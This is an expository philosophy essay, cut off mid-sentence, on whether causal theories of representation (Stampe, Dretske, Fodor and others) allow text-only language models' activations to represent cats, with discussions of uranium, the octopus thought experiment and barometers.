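# Causal Theories of Representation and Whether Language Models Represent Cats

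## The claim that language models represent cats, and the causal objection

A causal theory of representation explains how one thing comes to be about another. On such a theory, a thought is about cats because cats stand in a specified causal relation to it. Roughly, cats cause such thoughts. Philosophers have worked on these theories since the late 1970s, mostly to explain human and animal minds. Some now apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text by predicting what comes next.

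When a language model processes a sentence about cats, it computes patterns of numbers that reliably accompany talk of cats, and it is natural to call those patterns the model's representation of cats. But some models are trained only on text, and their inputs and outputs are also text, so cats have never acted on them directly. Cats caused people to write, and the writing shaped the models. If a state can be about cats only when cats cause it in the right way, then the patterns may not be about cats at all. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) use the example of cats to state this objection in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* before responding to it.

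### From a prompt to a prediction

Goldstein and Levinstein use the example prompt "The cat sat on the". The model receives it as a series of tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. For simplicity, we can treat each word here as one token. Each token starts as an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The initial embedding for "cat" is the same in every sentence, so it contains no information about the "The" before it.

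The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer a mechanism called self-attention updates the list for a token by mixing in information from that token and the ones before it. The list at "sat" can in this way come to reflect that "cat" was the previous word, or that "cat" is the subject of the verb. A small further network refines each list, and the next layer does the same again. From the final list at the last token, the second "the", the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. "Mat" gets some probability, and so do "banana" and "aardvark", though presumably much less. In symbols, the model computes

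P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each candidate token given all the tokens before it. To produce longer text, a program picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

An activation is the set of numbers that the model computes at some layer while it processes a particular input. Activations are temporary, but the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into activations and output, stay the same from one prompt to the next. Here, a "cat-related activation" means an activation pattern that reliably accompanies talk of cats, whatever it turns out to represent.

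*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages of training, which sets the model's weights. In pre-training, the model receives stretches of existing text, often from a collection of trillions of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Given the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* without its last word, an untrained model gives "way" about the same probability as any other token. The loss measures how poor the prediction was, and gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After a very large number of these steps, the model continues text well but is of little use in conversation. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, first on sample conversations and then towards answers that people prefer.

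Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that one source of scepticism is that pre-training does not directly reward a model for representing the world. But Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing except predict tokens, which they call the redescription fallacy. Researchers cannot infer a model's internal states from its training objective alone, so they have to examine the model.

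One way to look for representations inside a model is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that reads some property off the model's activations. Another is to trace which internal patterns feed into which. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers who did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, found the same core patterns for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, with language-specific processing at the end. If this holds for cats, a cat-related activation accompanies "chat" in a French sentence as well as the letters c-a-t.

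### Two causal histories

A cat-related activation has two causal histories, and the debate often runs them together.

The training history starts with cats. People kept them, were scratched by them and wrote about them. Some of that writing went into a corpus, and gradient descent on the corpus produced the model's weights. This history is long and ended before anyone used the model.

The run-time history is brief and starts with a prompt. Someone types "The cat sat on the", the model turns the words into lists of numbers, and the weights determine which activation results. Usually this history includes no cat, and the person typing may just want a familiar example. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that words often occur without the things they stand for, because people talk about what is absent,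 past, future, merely possible or fictional. But if someone types a question about the cat that is being sick on her carpet, a particular cat is part of the run-time history, because it caused her to type the question.

An activation depends on both the training history and the prompt. The prompt produces the activation, but the pattern would be meaningless without the training that set the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein connect this with an older distinction between what a person believes all along and what she has in mind at the moment. On this distinction, weights would store standing representations, and activations would be occurrent ones. Their hypothesis and the objection to it both concern activations.

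Human beings also have both kinds of history. Someone who sees a cat cross the road learned about cats in the past, and a cat is now reflecting light into her eyes. But a question can also make her think of cats. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, includes this kind of case among the standard difficulties for causal theories. In its example, a person thinks of dogs because someone asked her what kind of animal is named Fido.

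### Representation, content and error

A representation is a part of a system that stands for something else. In the usual vocabulary, given in Martínez's *Mental Representation* (2025), a representation's content is what it is about, and its vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. A town map on paper and the same map on a phone are different vehicles with the same content, the layout of the streets. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* points out that any effects a representation has come through its vehicle. In a language model, the candidate vehicles are activations, and the dispute is about whether they have content and, if so, what it is.

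Representations can be wrong. If a town pulls down a bridge that a map still shows, the map misrepresents the town; it doesn't become an accurate map of some other town with the bridge intact. Likewise, a person who mistakes a fox at dusk for a cat is in a state that is about a cat, though the animal in front of her is a fox. According to Millière and Buckner, this capacity for error separates a representation from a mere effect. They add that people who build language models often use "representation" more loosely, for any activation pattern that correlates with some feature of the input. In that sense, a cat-related activation represents cats by definition. The philosophical claim is stronger because it requires that the activation could misrepresent cats.

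Dennis Stampe, one of the founders of causal theories, used a photograph to explain why causation matters to representation. Judy and Trudy are identical twins, and the photograph is of Judy. It resembles Trudy just as much, so resemblance cannot be what makes it a picture of Judy. A bad photograph of Judy may hardly resemble her at all and still be of her. The photograph seems to be of Judy because she, not Trudy, stood in front of the camera. By the same reasoning, someone might doubt that a close fit between a model's internal states and facts about cats is enough to make those states about cats.

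The concept *cat* has cats as its content and is neither true nor false, while the thought that the cat is on the mat is true in some circumstances and false in others. Goldstein and Levinstein's hypothesis covers both kinds of content. It holds that activations refer to things in the world and that they have conditions under which they are true. The causal objection applies first to reference, but it also affects truth conditions, because a state that cannot refer to a cat can hardly be true or false about where the cat is.

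### The objection in steps

Goldstein and Levinstein introduce the problem in a discussion of whether a system needs senses in order to represent anything. Their words are that "naive causal conditions may make trouble for LLM representation". ("LLM" is short for large language model.) Perception, they observe, responds directly to cats in the environment, while a model's cat-related activations come from training on text that cats in turn caused. The passage dates from the preprint of 2024 and is still there in the version that Goldstein and Levinstein published in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in July 2026. Laid out as an argument, it goes like this:

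1. A state represents cats only if it stands in the right causal relation to cats.
2. Text causes a text-only model's cat-related activations; cats do not.
3. So those activations do not represent cats.

Goldstein and Levinstein use the word "naive" to signal that they do not accept the argument. They reply that the causal chain from cats continues through the text to the activations, and that causal theories must in any case allow more than one kind of causal relation. They conclude that the lack of senses is not a decisive objection to representation in language models.

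Williams calls a general version of this worry the text-boundedness challenge and traces it to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually starts answering one of the speakers in the other's place. Its replies may be convincing, but the octopus has never encountered the coconuts that the islander writes about and cannot connect the signal to them. Williams observes that the story has most force for someone who already assumes that a state can be about the outside world only through causal or informational links. Premise 1 is the causal version of that assumption. A recent overview, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), grants that models encode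 regularities of the world but raises a related doubt, because models acquire these regularities through text prediction, without the bodily action and social participation that many theories treat as necessary for meaning.

### What is not in dispute, and what is at stake

The argument is about a model's internal states, not about whether the text it prints has meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the difference with a person who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. One can ask whether the sentences mean anything when she says them, but it would be odd to question whether she has a mind for that reason. Conversely, printed words might inherit a meaning from the community that uses them even if nothing inside the model represents anything.

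Understanding is also a separate question from representation. Bender and Koller asked about understanding of language, and Williams, who borrows their octopus example, notes that his own question about representation is different. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a system might represent its surroundings without being conscious. Some philosophers would object, because they think representation depends on conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein mostly set such theories aside and consider those that explain representation by physical processes, a group that includes causal theories.

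Whether language models can represent cats matters because, on Goldstein and Levinstein's account, beliefs and desires are built out of internal representations and dispositions to act. A system that cannot represent cats therefore cannot believe that the cat is on the mat or want the cat fed. Desires also bear on whether a system can be harmed, since on one prominent view harm is the frustration of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that more may be necessary, such as consciousness. They also mention safety, because much of the concern that powerful AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human ones presupposes that the systems have goals and some view of the world. If the objection works for cats, it also works for other things, such as people, money and power stations.

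Goldstein and Levinstein's own survey reveals a weakness in this reasoning. According to interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. On this view, a system could have beliefs even if its internal states failed to meet a causal condition. Representation is not sufficient for a mind either. Goldstein and Levinstein think the case for representation is strong but find the evidence on beliefs and desires inconclusive, mainly because a model's behaviour can change so much with the wording of a prompt.

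### Where the argument can be resisted

Premise 2 could mean that cats affect the model only through text, which is true of every text-only model. It could also mean that cats are not among the causes at all. That is false of the training history, because if cats had never existed, people would have written different things and the weights would be different. For the run-time history, it depends on the prompt, as the example of the cat on the carpet shows. The conclusion follows only if both premises are about the same causal relation, so anyone who reads premise 2 as a claim about direct causation needs a version of premise 1 that requires direct causation.

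Even if the chain through text is good enough, the activation might be about something in that chain other than cats. Text is a nearer cause of the activation than any cat is, so the activation could be about the word "cat", or about the sorts of sentences in which people use it. Vision raises the same difficulty. Egan notes that when someone sees a cat, the catlike pattern on the retina also causes what happens in the brain, and a theory that counts every cause as content cannot pick out the animal. A model might therefore have representations, despite the objection, and still represent only text.

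The remaining issue is the strength of premise 1, particularly the word "right". Martínez describes the simplest possible theory, on which a representation is about whatever causes it, and remarks that no one has ever endorsed it. It works well enough for photographs but fails for the fox at dusk. The fox caused the state, so on this theory the state would be about the fox and there would be no mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also reports Jerry Fodor's argument that causation alone does not fix content. Stampe, Fodor and Fred Dretske each add conditions on the causal relation, and a text-only model might meet some and fail others.

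## What causal theories of representation require

On the simplest causal theory, a type of mental state is about whatever reliably causes it. Fodor calls this the crude causal theory. Let CAT stand for the type of brain state that occurs when someone thinks of cats. Cats cause CAT, but so do foxes at dusk. The crude theory therefore implies that CAT is about cats or foxes at dusk, and that a person who thinks CAT on seeing a fox at dusk is right.

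*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor 1984) sets out this difficulty at length. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem, because the unwanted content contains an "or". The problem remains even if cats cause CAT more often than foxes do. Suppose that a cat is present in 95 of every 100 cases in which CAT occurs, and a fox at dusk in the other five. CAT then correlates well with cats, but it correlates perfectly with "cat or fox at dusk", so if the best correlation determines content, CAT means "cat or fox at dusk". Requiring a reliable cause does not solve the problem either, because mistakes can be reliable too. Robert Cummins points out in *Covariance II*, a chapter of *Meaning and Mental Representation*, that some people systematically take shrews for mice. Even a one-off mistake counts as reliable if one describes its circumstances in enough detail.

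Besides perceptual mistakes, a drug or an electrode in the brain might set off CAT, and neither should be part of what CAT means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* add that the problem can arise without any false belief. Someone who thinks of dogs because she was asked about Fido has made no error, but a causal theorist must still explain why her thought is about dogs and not the question. The theorist must also explain why a thought is about an animal and not the light it reflects. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both problems at once "the hard problem".

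Causal theorists want to explain how a physical state can be about anything at all, so they may not appeal to facts about what the state means or what anyone believes or intends. Fodor makes this an explicit condition, and much of the argument over causal theories is about whether they rely on such facts without acknowledging it.

### Stampe: optimal conditions

Stampe presented his theory in "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation" (1977). As Goldstein and Levinstein formulate it, a mental state represents that p if and only if it is causally correlated with p under optimal conditions, which are the biologically normal ones in which the mechanisms that produce the state work well. What a state represents therefore depends on what would cause it under those conditions, regardless of what actually caused it this time.

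One of Stampe's examples is a tree stump, whose rings represent the tree's age. A tree normally adds one ring a year. But it may add none in a drought, and insects that bore into the wood may leave marks that look like extra rings, so the count can be wrong. On Stampe's account, the rings still represent the tree's age because in normal conditions its age would determine the number of rings.

The theory gives the intuitive answer in the fox case. Dusk is a poor time for identifying animals. In good light, at close range and with a clear view, cats cause CAT and foxes do not, so CAT is about cats and the person who applies it to a fox at dusk is mistaken. If she still confuses the two in good light, she may have a concept of some broader group of animals and no concept of cats.

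Fodor objects that this is circular. Even if CAT means cat in daylight, both cats and foxes cause CAT in poor light, so the same brain state could mean cat by day and "cat or fox" at dusk. There must be some reason, beyond the fact that they are daylight conditions, why the daylight conditions determine what the state means at dusk.

Fodor also doubts that anyone can separate causes from background conditions without appealing to a purpose. A mercury thermometer represents the temperature of the air, and the vacuum in its tube is a background condition, because thermometers are for measuring temperature. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket also varies slightly with the temperature of the air, and with the temperature of her body, but nothing makes one of these what the coin represents and the other a condition for its representing accurately. Fodor concludes that talk of normal conditions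 works only for things that have a function. Teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on what a state was selected or trained to do, develops Stampe's earlier suggestion that functions might help.

Any theory of this type also has trouble explaining some false beliefs. If a belief's content is whatever would cause it when everything works properly, then a belief formed under those conditions cannot be false. Yet careful people with good eyesight and good evidence are sometimes wrong.

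### Dretske: information and a learning period

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) Dretske starts from information, which he defines by probability. A state M carries the information that p if

P(p | M) = 1,

that is, if p is certain given that M occurs, provided that the background conditions hold. Spots carry the information that Colleen has measles if, in the circumstances, nobody gets such spots without having measles. A state usually carries a great deal of information at once. One that makes it certain that an animal is a cat also makes it certain that the animal is a mammal. Dretske identifies the content of a state with the most specific information it carries about its object, so the content in this case is cat and not mammal.

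Information in this sense cannot be false. When a fox at dusk triggers CAT, the state does not carry the information that a cat is there. To allow for error, Dretske separates the period in which a state acquires its content from the time afterwards. During this learning period, a teacher makes sure that the learner gets clear signals from cats, and CAT develops as a response to those signals. If a fox triggers CAT after the learning period, the state still means cat, so it is false.

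Fodor has two preliminary complaints. The first is that learning has no clear end, since people go on correcting their use of a concept for years, and the line between true and false thoughts can hardly depend on such a vague boundary. The second is that the account applies only to learned states, so it implies that a creature could be born with true information but never with false information. The first complaint, at least, does not apply to a language model with fixed weights, because its training stops at a definite point.

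The main objection applies to both animals and machines. Suppose that a fox had walked past at dusk on the last day of the learning period. It would have triggered CAT, since a fox does trigger CAT the day after. So training connected CAT with "cat or fox at dusk", even though no fox came by. Dretske cannot easily dismiss what would have happened, because he relies on it in another example. He imagines a planet with two different liquids that both seem just like water. Someone there learns the concept of water from samples of only one liquid. Dretske holds that her concept covers both, because the second liquid would also have triggered it if she had come across it.

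Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected a response to the fox. But then content depends on what the teacher means to teach. The teacher's intentions are about cats, so the theory would explain one mind's representations by assuming another's.

Dretske gives functions a larger role in a later paper, "Misrepresentation" (1986). Feser (2010) summarises the central example, a faulty doorbell. When it rings by itself, its ringing still means someone has pressed the button, because its function is to indicate that someone has. People gave the doorbell this function, so Dretske looks for natural functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes and finds candidates in biological needs. Certain marine bacteria have a magnetic sensor that normally guides them away from water with too much oxygen for them, but a nearby magnet can send them the wrong way. If CAT has the function of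 indicating cats, CAT misrepresents when a fox triggers it. The usual objection is that functions may not be specific enough. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes rabbits that survive because certain neurons make them freeze when a dog is near. Those neurons would protect the rabbits just as well if their function were to respond to anything that looks like a dog.

### Fodor: asymmetric dependence

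In *Psychosemantics* (1987), and in more detail in *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor gives up the search for special conditions or periods. He compares the causes of a state with one another and asks which of them depend on which. In the encyclopedia's formulation, with cats filled in, CAT means cat if

1. it is a law that cats cause CAT;
2. whenever things other than cats cause CAT, their doing so depends asymmetrically on the fact that cats cause it;
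3. this dependence is synchronic: it holds between the laws as they are now, and is not a matter of which connection came first.

The second condition contains the new idea, which is that the connection between foxes and CAT depends on the connection between cats and CAT, but not the other way round. If cats did not cause CAT, foxes at dusk would not cause it either, but cats would still cause CAT even if foxes at dusk did not. This is because foxes cause CAT only when people take them for cats. A person who learns to recognise a fox in poor light will stop thinking CAT when she sees one, but will still think CAT when she sees a cat. So CAT means cat, and thinking CAT on seeing a fox at dusk is a mistake.

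Fodor added the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. Food made the dogs salivate, and later a bell did too, because it had accompanied food. The bell's effect depends historically on the food's effect, but salivation does not mean food. Asymmetric dependence therefore requires that if the connection between cats and CAT broke today, the other connections to CAT would break at the same moment.

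Cummins objects that the two conditional statements are both true only if one tests them in different ways. He uses mice and shrews, but the same reasoning applies to cats and foxes. Cats cause a certain visual appearance, which causes CAT, and foxes at dusk cause the same appearance. To show that cats would still cause CAT if foxes did not, Fodor must imagine that foxes stop producing the appearance. To show that foxes would not cause CAT if cats did not, he must imagine that the appearance stops causing CAT. But if a disease disfigured every cat so that cats no longer produced the appearance, foxes at dusk would still cause CAT even though cats did not, so the link from foxes to CAT would not depend on the link from cats to CAT. A defender can stipulate which change to imagine in each case. Cummins admits that he has no decisive answer to that, though he finds it hard to believe that such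 a contrived condition explains why a thought is about mice.

The account may also be circular. It holds that a fox's power to cause a certain event in the brain depends on a cat's power to cause it. The obvious explanation is that CAT means cat and that people confuse foxes with cats, but this assumes the meaning that the dependence was supposed to explain.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that some causes bypass recognition. An electrode could trigger CAT in someone's brain whether or not cats can do so, so the second condition would fail for nearly every human thought. The same problem arises for language models, whose activations researchers routinely alter. In experiments that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers directly altered the activations of a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and the model's next move changed as it should if those activations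 represented the board. Someone could write a cat-related pattern into a model in the same way, without a cat causing it. Unless Fodor has a principled reason for leaving out such causes, his condition excludes people and machines alike.

### Absent cats and unicorns

Suppose someone asks a child which animals purr, and she thinks of cats although none are near. All three philosophers can allow for such thoughts because they assign content to a type of state, and a particular occurrence of that type may be caused by something other than what it represents. For Stampe, the child's thought is about cats because cats would cause thoughts of that type in optimal conditions. For Dretske, it is about cats because earlier thoughts of that type carried information about cats while she was learning. For Fodor, the question prompts the thought only because cats can cause thoughts of that type.

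Fodor's answer works best here. Hearing a question is normal, so questions cause CAT in normal conditions, just as cats do, and Stampe still has to explain why CAT isn't partly about questions. Dretske treats a state as false if it occurs after the learning period without carrying the information that gave it its content. That rule gives the right result for the fox, but it would also make the child's thought false, even though she answered correctly.

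Still, none of the three requires a cat to be among the causes of each thought about cats. This weakens the objection that a language model's cat-related activation can't represent cats because a prompt produced it and no cat was involved. In that respect, the activation is like the child's thought. The objector has to show that the model's training never gave this type of activation the right connection with cats.

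Causal theories have trouble explaining thoughts about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. Fodor observed in 1984 that a picture can be of something merely possible, but merely possible things can't cause anything. If a state is about what causes it, thoughts about unicorns should be impossible, but they are common, even among people who don't believe in unicorns.

One reply is that laws connect properties, so a law could connect the property of being a unicorn with the state UNICORN even though there are no unicorns. If there were any, they would cause the state. Fodor can give this reply because his first condition concerns laws, and Stampe's conditional wording leaves room for something similar. The reply fails for individual things that do not exist, such as Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers believed was closer to the sun than Mercury. Laws do not concern individuals,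 so there is no law about Vulcan.

Another reply is that UNICORN is made up of representations of a horse, a horn and the relation between them, each of which gets its content from real things. Dretske probably needs an answer like this, since no teacher can train anyone on unicorns, and no state can guarantee that one is present.

Premise 1 of the objection is too simple, because a state can represent unicorns even though no unicorn has ever caused anything. The objector can narrow the premise by claiming that only simple representations need causes, and that complex ones inherit their content from simple ones. This change doesn't obviously help the case that a text-only model represents cats. If the model represents cats by combining representations of fur, whiskers and purring, the same doubt arises about those, because the model has had no more contact with fur than with cats.

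### The barometer

Goldstein and Levinstein borrow from Stampe an example that concerns the causal relation itself. When air pressure falls, the reading on a barometer drops, and later a storm arrives. The reading represents the storm, but the storm does not cause the reading, nor does the reading cause the storm. They have a common cause:

reading ← falling pressure → storm

Goldstein and Levinstein argue from this that any causal theory must be pluralistic, meaning that it must accept several kinds of causal relation as a basis for representation. They think informational theories have an advantage here, because a reading can carry information about a storm whatever causal route connects the two.

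Someone could object that the barometer does not represent the storm. Perhaps it represents only the pressure, and people who know about weather infer the storm from that. People also made the barometer for a purpose, so its content may come from their purposes, as a thermometer's does.

Even if the example works, pluralism has a problem, which Fodor illustrated with a barometer while criticising a different view, that a thing represents whatever one can find out from it. One can learn about the weather from a barometer, but also about the barometer from the weather, because the reading is probably low during a storm. Nobody thinks that a storm represents a barometer. Causation has a direction, which was one of the attractions of causal theories over theories based on resemblance. The correlation between two effects of a common cause has no direction, so a theorist who lets it support representation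 needs another way to decide which effect represents the other.

A text-only model has a different causal structure:

cats → writing → training → weights → cat-related activation

A prompt then joins the chain at the last step. Cats are at the beginning of this chain, whereas the storm is not on any causal path to the barometer's reading. If the barometer represents the storm, direct causation cannot be necessary for representation. This does not show that a chain through text is sufficient. The barometer responds reliably to pressure, and pressure reliably indicates storms, but the example does not settle whether text connects a model with cats in a comparable way.

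### Whether the theories require direct contact

The word "only" in Premise 1 makes the right causal relation a necessary condition, so a state without it cannot represent cats. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports that Stampe, Dretske and Fodor gave sufficient conditions instead, and cites pages from all three. They held that a state means cat *if* cats cause it in the right way, but left open that a state might get its content differently. The encyclopedia article makes this point against the philosopher Todd Buras, who had attributed to all three the view that a representation's object must be among its causes. Causal theorists need to leave room for other sources of content to account for representations of things no one can interact with, such as the number seven or the operation of addition.

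Some textual evidence supports reading the theories as giving necessary conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein state the theories of Stampe and Dretske with "if and only if", and in 1984 Fodor said that he was looking for a condition of that form. Retreating to sufficient conditions is also somewhat unsatisfying. The encyclopedia calls this reply ad hoc in the case of unicorns, which would be ordinary physical things if they existed. The reply is even harder to accept for cats, because if they can be represented without the right causal relation, it is unclear what the theory was needed for. So the objector may reasonably restrict premise 1 to familiar kinds of thing that exist. However, this restricted premise is an addition to the three theories and needs its own argument.

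Even if causation is necessary, it might not have to be direct, and the texts support the case for language models more clearly on this point. In *Psychosemantics* Fodor asks how a thought can be about protons, which no one has ever perceived. He answers that protons leave perceptible traces and that people have mechanisms, mostly inference, that respond specifically to these traces. In a passage that Cummins quotes, Fodor writes that what counts is "the existence of a reliable mind/world correlation", however the mechanism produces it. A physicist can be connected with protons through a detector, a computer and a good deal of theory. Fodor requires the connection to be reliable and the response to be specific to protons, but in this passage he does not require a short causal chain. Under his third condition, how a state came to be connected with cats does not matter either, if the present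 connections depend on one another in the right way.

Cummins thinks Fodor reaches this result without explaining enough. People recognise cats, and especially protons, by inferring from what they already know, and this knowledge consists of representations. A theorist who says that thoughts are about cats because they correlate with cats, and then explains the correlation by the thinker's knowledge of cats, is reasoning in a circle. Fodor avoids the circle only in his wording, by referring to the mechanism behind the correlation without describing how it works. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the fluid that scientists once believed to be heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. Such a definition picks something out without explaining it. The objection counts against causal theories in general, and it gives no reason to prefer direct causes to indirect ones.

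Dretske's definition of information doesn't limit the length of the chain either. In a remark that Fodor quotes, Dretske says a message carries information about a thing to the extent that one could learn about the thing from it. But his definition also requires a probability of 1, meaning that the signal must make what it indicates certain, and this is hard for a text-only model to satisfy. People write about dead cats and fictional cats, and they sometimes lie, so text about a cat rarely makes it certain that the cat exists. If Dretske's theory excludes language models because text is unreliable, the same standard would also call into question much of what people learn from one another.

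Stampe's theory poses a different obstacle, because his optimal conditions are biologically normal ones and a language model has no biology. Someone arguing that the model represents cats would need some other standard for working properly. In an earlier paper, Stampe held that a thing represents a situation only if one could come to know the situation from it, assuming the representation is faithful. This condition concerns what one can learn from a representation and does not mention perception.

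Other causal theories come closer to what the objector needs. Robert Rupert's "best test" theory of 1999, which the encyclopedia also describes, is stated as an "if and only if". It applies to simple concepts of natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, and relies on a creature's own history of interactions. Suppose a creature has met three kinds of thing. The first triggered a certain state on four of six occasions, the second on all three, and the third on one of four. The state refers to the second kind because that kind has the highest rate, even though the first triggered the state more times. On this theory, CAT refers to cats rather than foxes, since cats trigger it in most conditions and foxes only in poor ones. But a creature that has never interacted with a cat has no rate for cats, and reading about cats may not count as interacting with them.

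Rupert's theory has trouble with words even for humans. A child may think of pigs every time someone asks which animal goes "oink, oink", but often fail to recognise a real pig. The question then triggers her thought more efficiently than pigs do, so by Rupert's rule the thought would refer to the question.

Jesse Prinz's account, which Artiga (2012) describes as a combination of Fodor's theory and Dretske's, adds a condition about a concept's origin. On Prinz's view, a concept must correlate with the things it refers to, and one of those things must also have been its "incipient cause", meaning that it led to the concept's formation. If a cat affects a language model only through someone's description, whether it can be an incipient cause depends on how indirect Prinz's condition allows that cause to be.

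People often introduce a requirement of direct contact when they apply causal theories to language models. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, grants that these models lack "direct causal coupling to the world", at least in the sense that matters to causal theorists, but argues that their output can be meaningful anyway. He observes that Dretske and Fodor were explaining the content of perceptions and beliefs, and that their followers usually extend the account to public language through testimony and deference, which lead back to people who have had causal contact with the world. He argues that such an extension needs a further account of how content is preserved as it passes from perceivers to speakers to texts and then through statistical training. Saul Kripke's account of how names pass from one speaker to another is one possible source for this.

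So the theories of Stampe, Dretske and Fodor do not rule out text-only models merely for lacking direct contact with cats, though such models could still fail to meet the theories' requirements.

| Theory | When CAT is about cats | Why the fox at dusk is a mistake | Indirect causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stampe (1977) | Cats would cause CAT in optimal conditions | Dusk is not optimal, and in good conditions foxes would not cause CAT | Can count, but biological normality defines the optimal conditions |
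| Dretske (1981) | During learning, CAT made it certain that a cat was present | The fox triggers CAT after CAT has acquired its content | Can count if the chain preserves certainty |
| Dretske (1986) | CAT has the function of indicating cats | CAT occurs without the thing it has the function of indicating | Can count if they fit the function |
| Fodor (1987, 1990) | It is a law that cats cause CAT, and all other causes of CAT depend asymmetrically on that law | Foxes cause CAT only because cats do | Can count if the correlation is reliable and specific to cats |
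| Rupert (1999) | Cats trigger CAT at a higher rate than any other natural kind does | Foxes trigger CAT only in poor conditions, so their rate is lower | Doubtful, because only the subject's own interactions count |

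## Whether a causal chain through text is enough

Premise 2 of the objection is that text, not cats, causes a text-only model's cat-related activations. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause them too. Suppose a cat knocks a vase off a shelf and its owner complains about this online. The cat caused the complaint, and if the complaint ends up in a training corpus, it slightly changes the weights on which the model's cat-related activations depend. The cause of a cause is ordinarily also a cause. For example, someone who sets fire to a curtain has burned down the house if the fire spreads from the curtain and destroys it. Cats cause the activations in the same sense, and Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that even a naive causal condition may not prevent models from referring to cats.

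This single-paragraph reply establishes that a causal chain exists, but a critic could still doubt whether a chain through text connects a mind with cats in the way that seeing them does.

### Learning about uranium

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a fuller version of the reply. They ask what could connect a model's activations with things outside language, and they call such a connection referential grounding. Part of what it requires, in their view, is a causal-informational relation: one thing carries information about another because causation has produced a correlation between them. Smoke carries information about fire in this way. (They also require that training give the states a suitable function.)

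Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text bears the world's "imprint". People write about what they have seen, done and heard, so their writing depends on what the world is like. Even the arrangement of words depends on it to some extent. In stories, the order of the clauses usually follows the order of events, as in "veni, vidi, vici", and words for closely related things tend to appear close together. A model that learns which words occur together therefore also learns something about how the things they refer to are related.

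Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any and know about it only from school, films and the news. But someone who worries that a hostile government is enriching uranium is still worrying about uranium. In a later post about the paper, on the Brains Blog in 2026, they add the examples of quarks and ancient cities. On their view, a language model is one more link in the chain of social transmission that runs from physicists to newspaper readers. If indirect contact is enough for the readers' thoughts to be about uranium, a critic has to explain why it is not enough for the model's representations.

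One possible objection is that the model depends on people for its connection with uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people can depend on others in this way too. It would be a problem if the model's states had meaning only because someone interpreted them, as when ants happen to trace a word in the sand. A newspaper reader gets her thoughts about uranium from other people, but nobody has to interpret those thoughts for them to be about uranium. The same could be true of a model's activations.

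A better explanation appeals to the reader's other experience. She has handled metal and felt how heavy some things are, so when she reads that uranium is a heavy metal, she can connect the description with things she has encountered. A text-only model has no such experience. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case.

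The difference recalls a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters. Someone who had already learned a few hundred Chinese words by using them around the house could get much further with the same dictionary. Perhaps the newspaper reader can learn indirectly only because she learned some words directly.

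This objection is hard to state as a causal theory, though. A causal theory explains a thought about uranium by the thinker's causal relation to uranium, and handling iron puts nobody in causal contact with uranium. The reader's experience of iron might still matter if she builds her concept of uranium out of simpler concepts, such as *metal* and *heavy*. But "heavy metal" also fits lead. Her thought seems to be about uranium rather than lead because a causal chain leads back through the newspaper to people who work with uranium. A text-only model has that chain too. The objector could insist that a mind must learn some concepts directly before it can acquire others through a chain, but this would be an additional principle that the theories of Stampe, Dretske and Fodor don't contain.

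Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, reaches a conclusion similar to Coelho Mollo and Millière's. He treats grounding as a matter of degree and holds that language models have an "indirect causal grounding", because they learn from text by people who are in direct causal contact with the world. He illustrates this with a character called Papageno, who has grown up in a bare room without any direct contact with the world outside. Papageno has a radio, a telephone, and all the unillustrated books and newspapers he wants. Lyre thinks Papageno is in essentially the same situation as a language model.

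If Papageno had read a shelf of books about cats and spent his evenings on the telephone with cat owners, it would be strange to deny that he could think about cats. But he has a human body. He gets hungry and cold, hears voices, and can touch his own hair, which must help him imagine fur. He can also ask the cat owners questions. So the example supports the claim that a mind can represent cats without having met one, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a system can do so without having perceived anything.

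Lyre's argument relies on structure as well as the causal chain. He says that language models acquire their indirect grounding by developing world models, which are internal representations structured similarly to some part of the world, and that their success would otherwise be mysterious. This part of his argument could be correct even if a causal chain by itself contributed very little.

### The octopus at the end of the cable

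The opposing intuition comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, the source of the octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them. (NLU is natural language understanding.) Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

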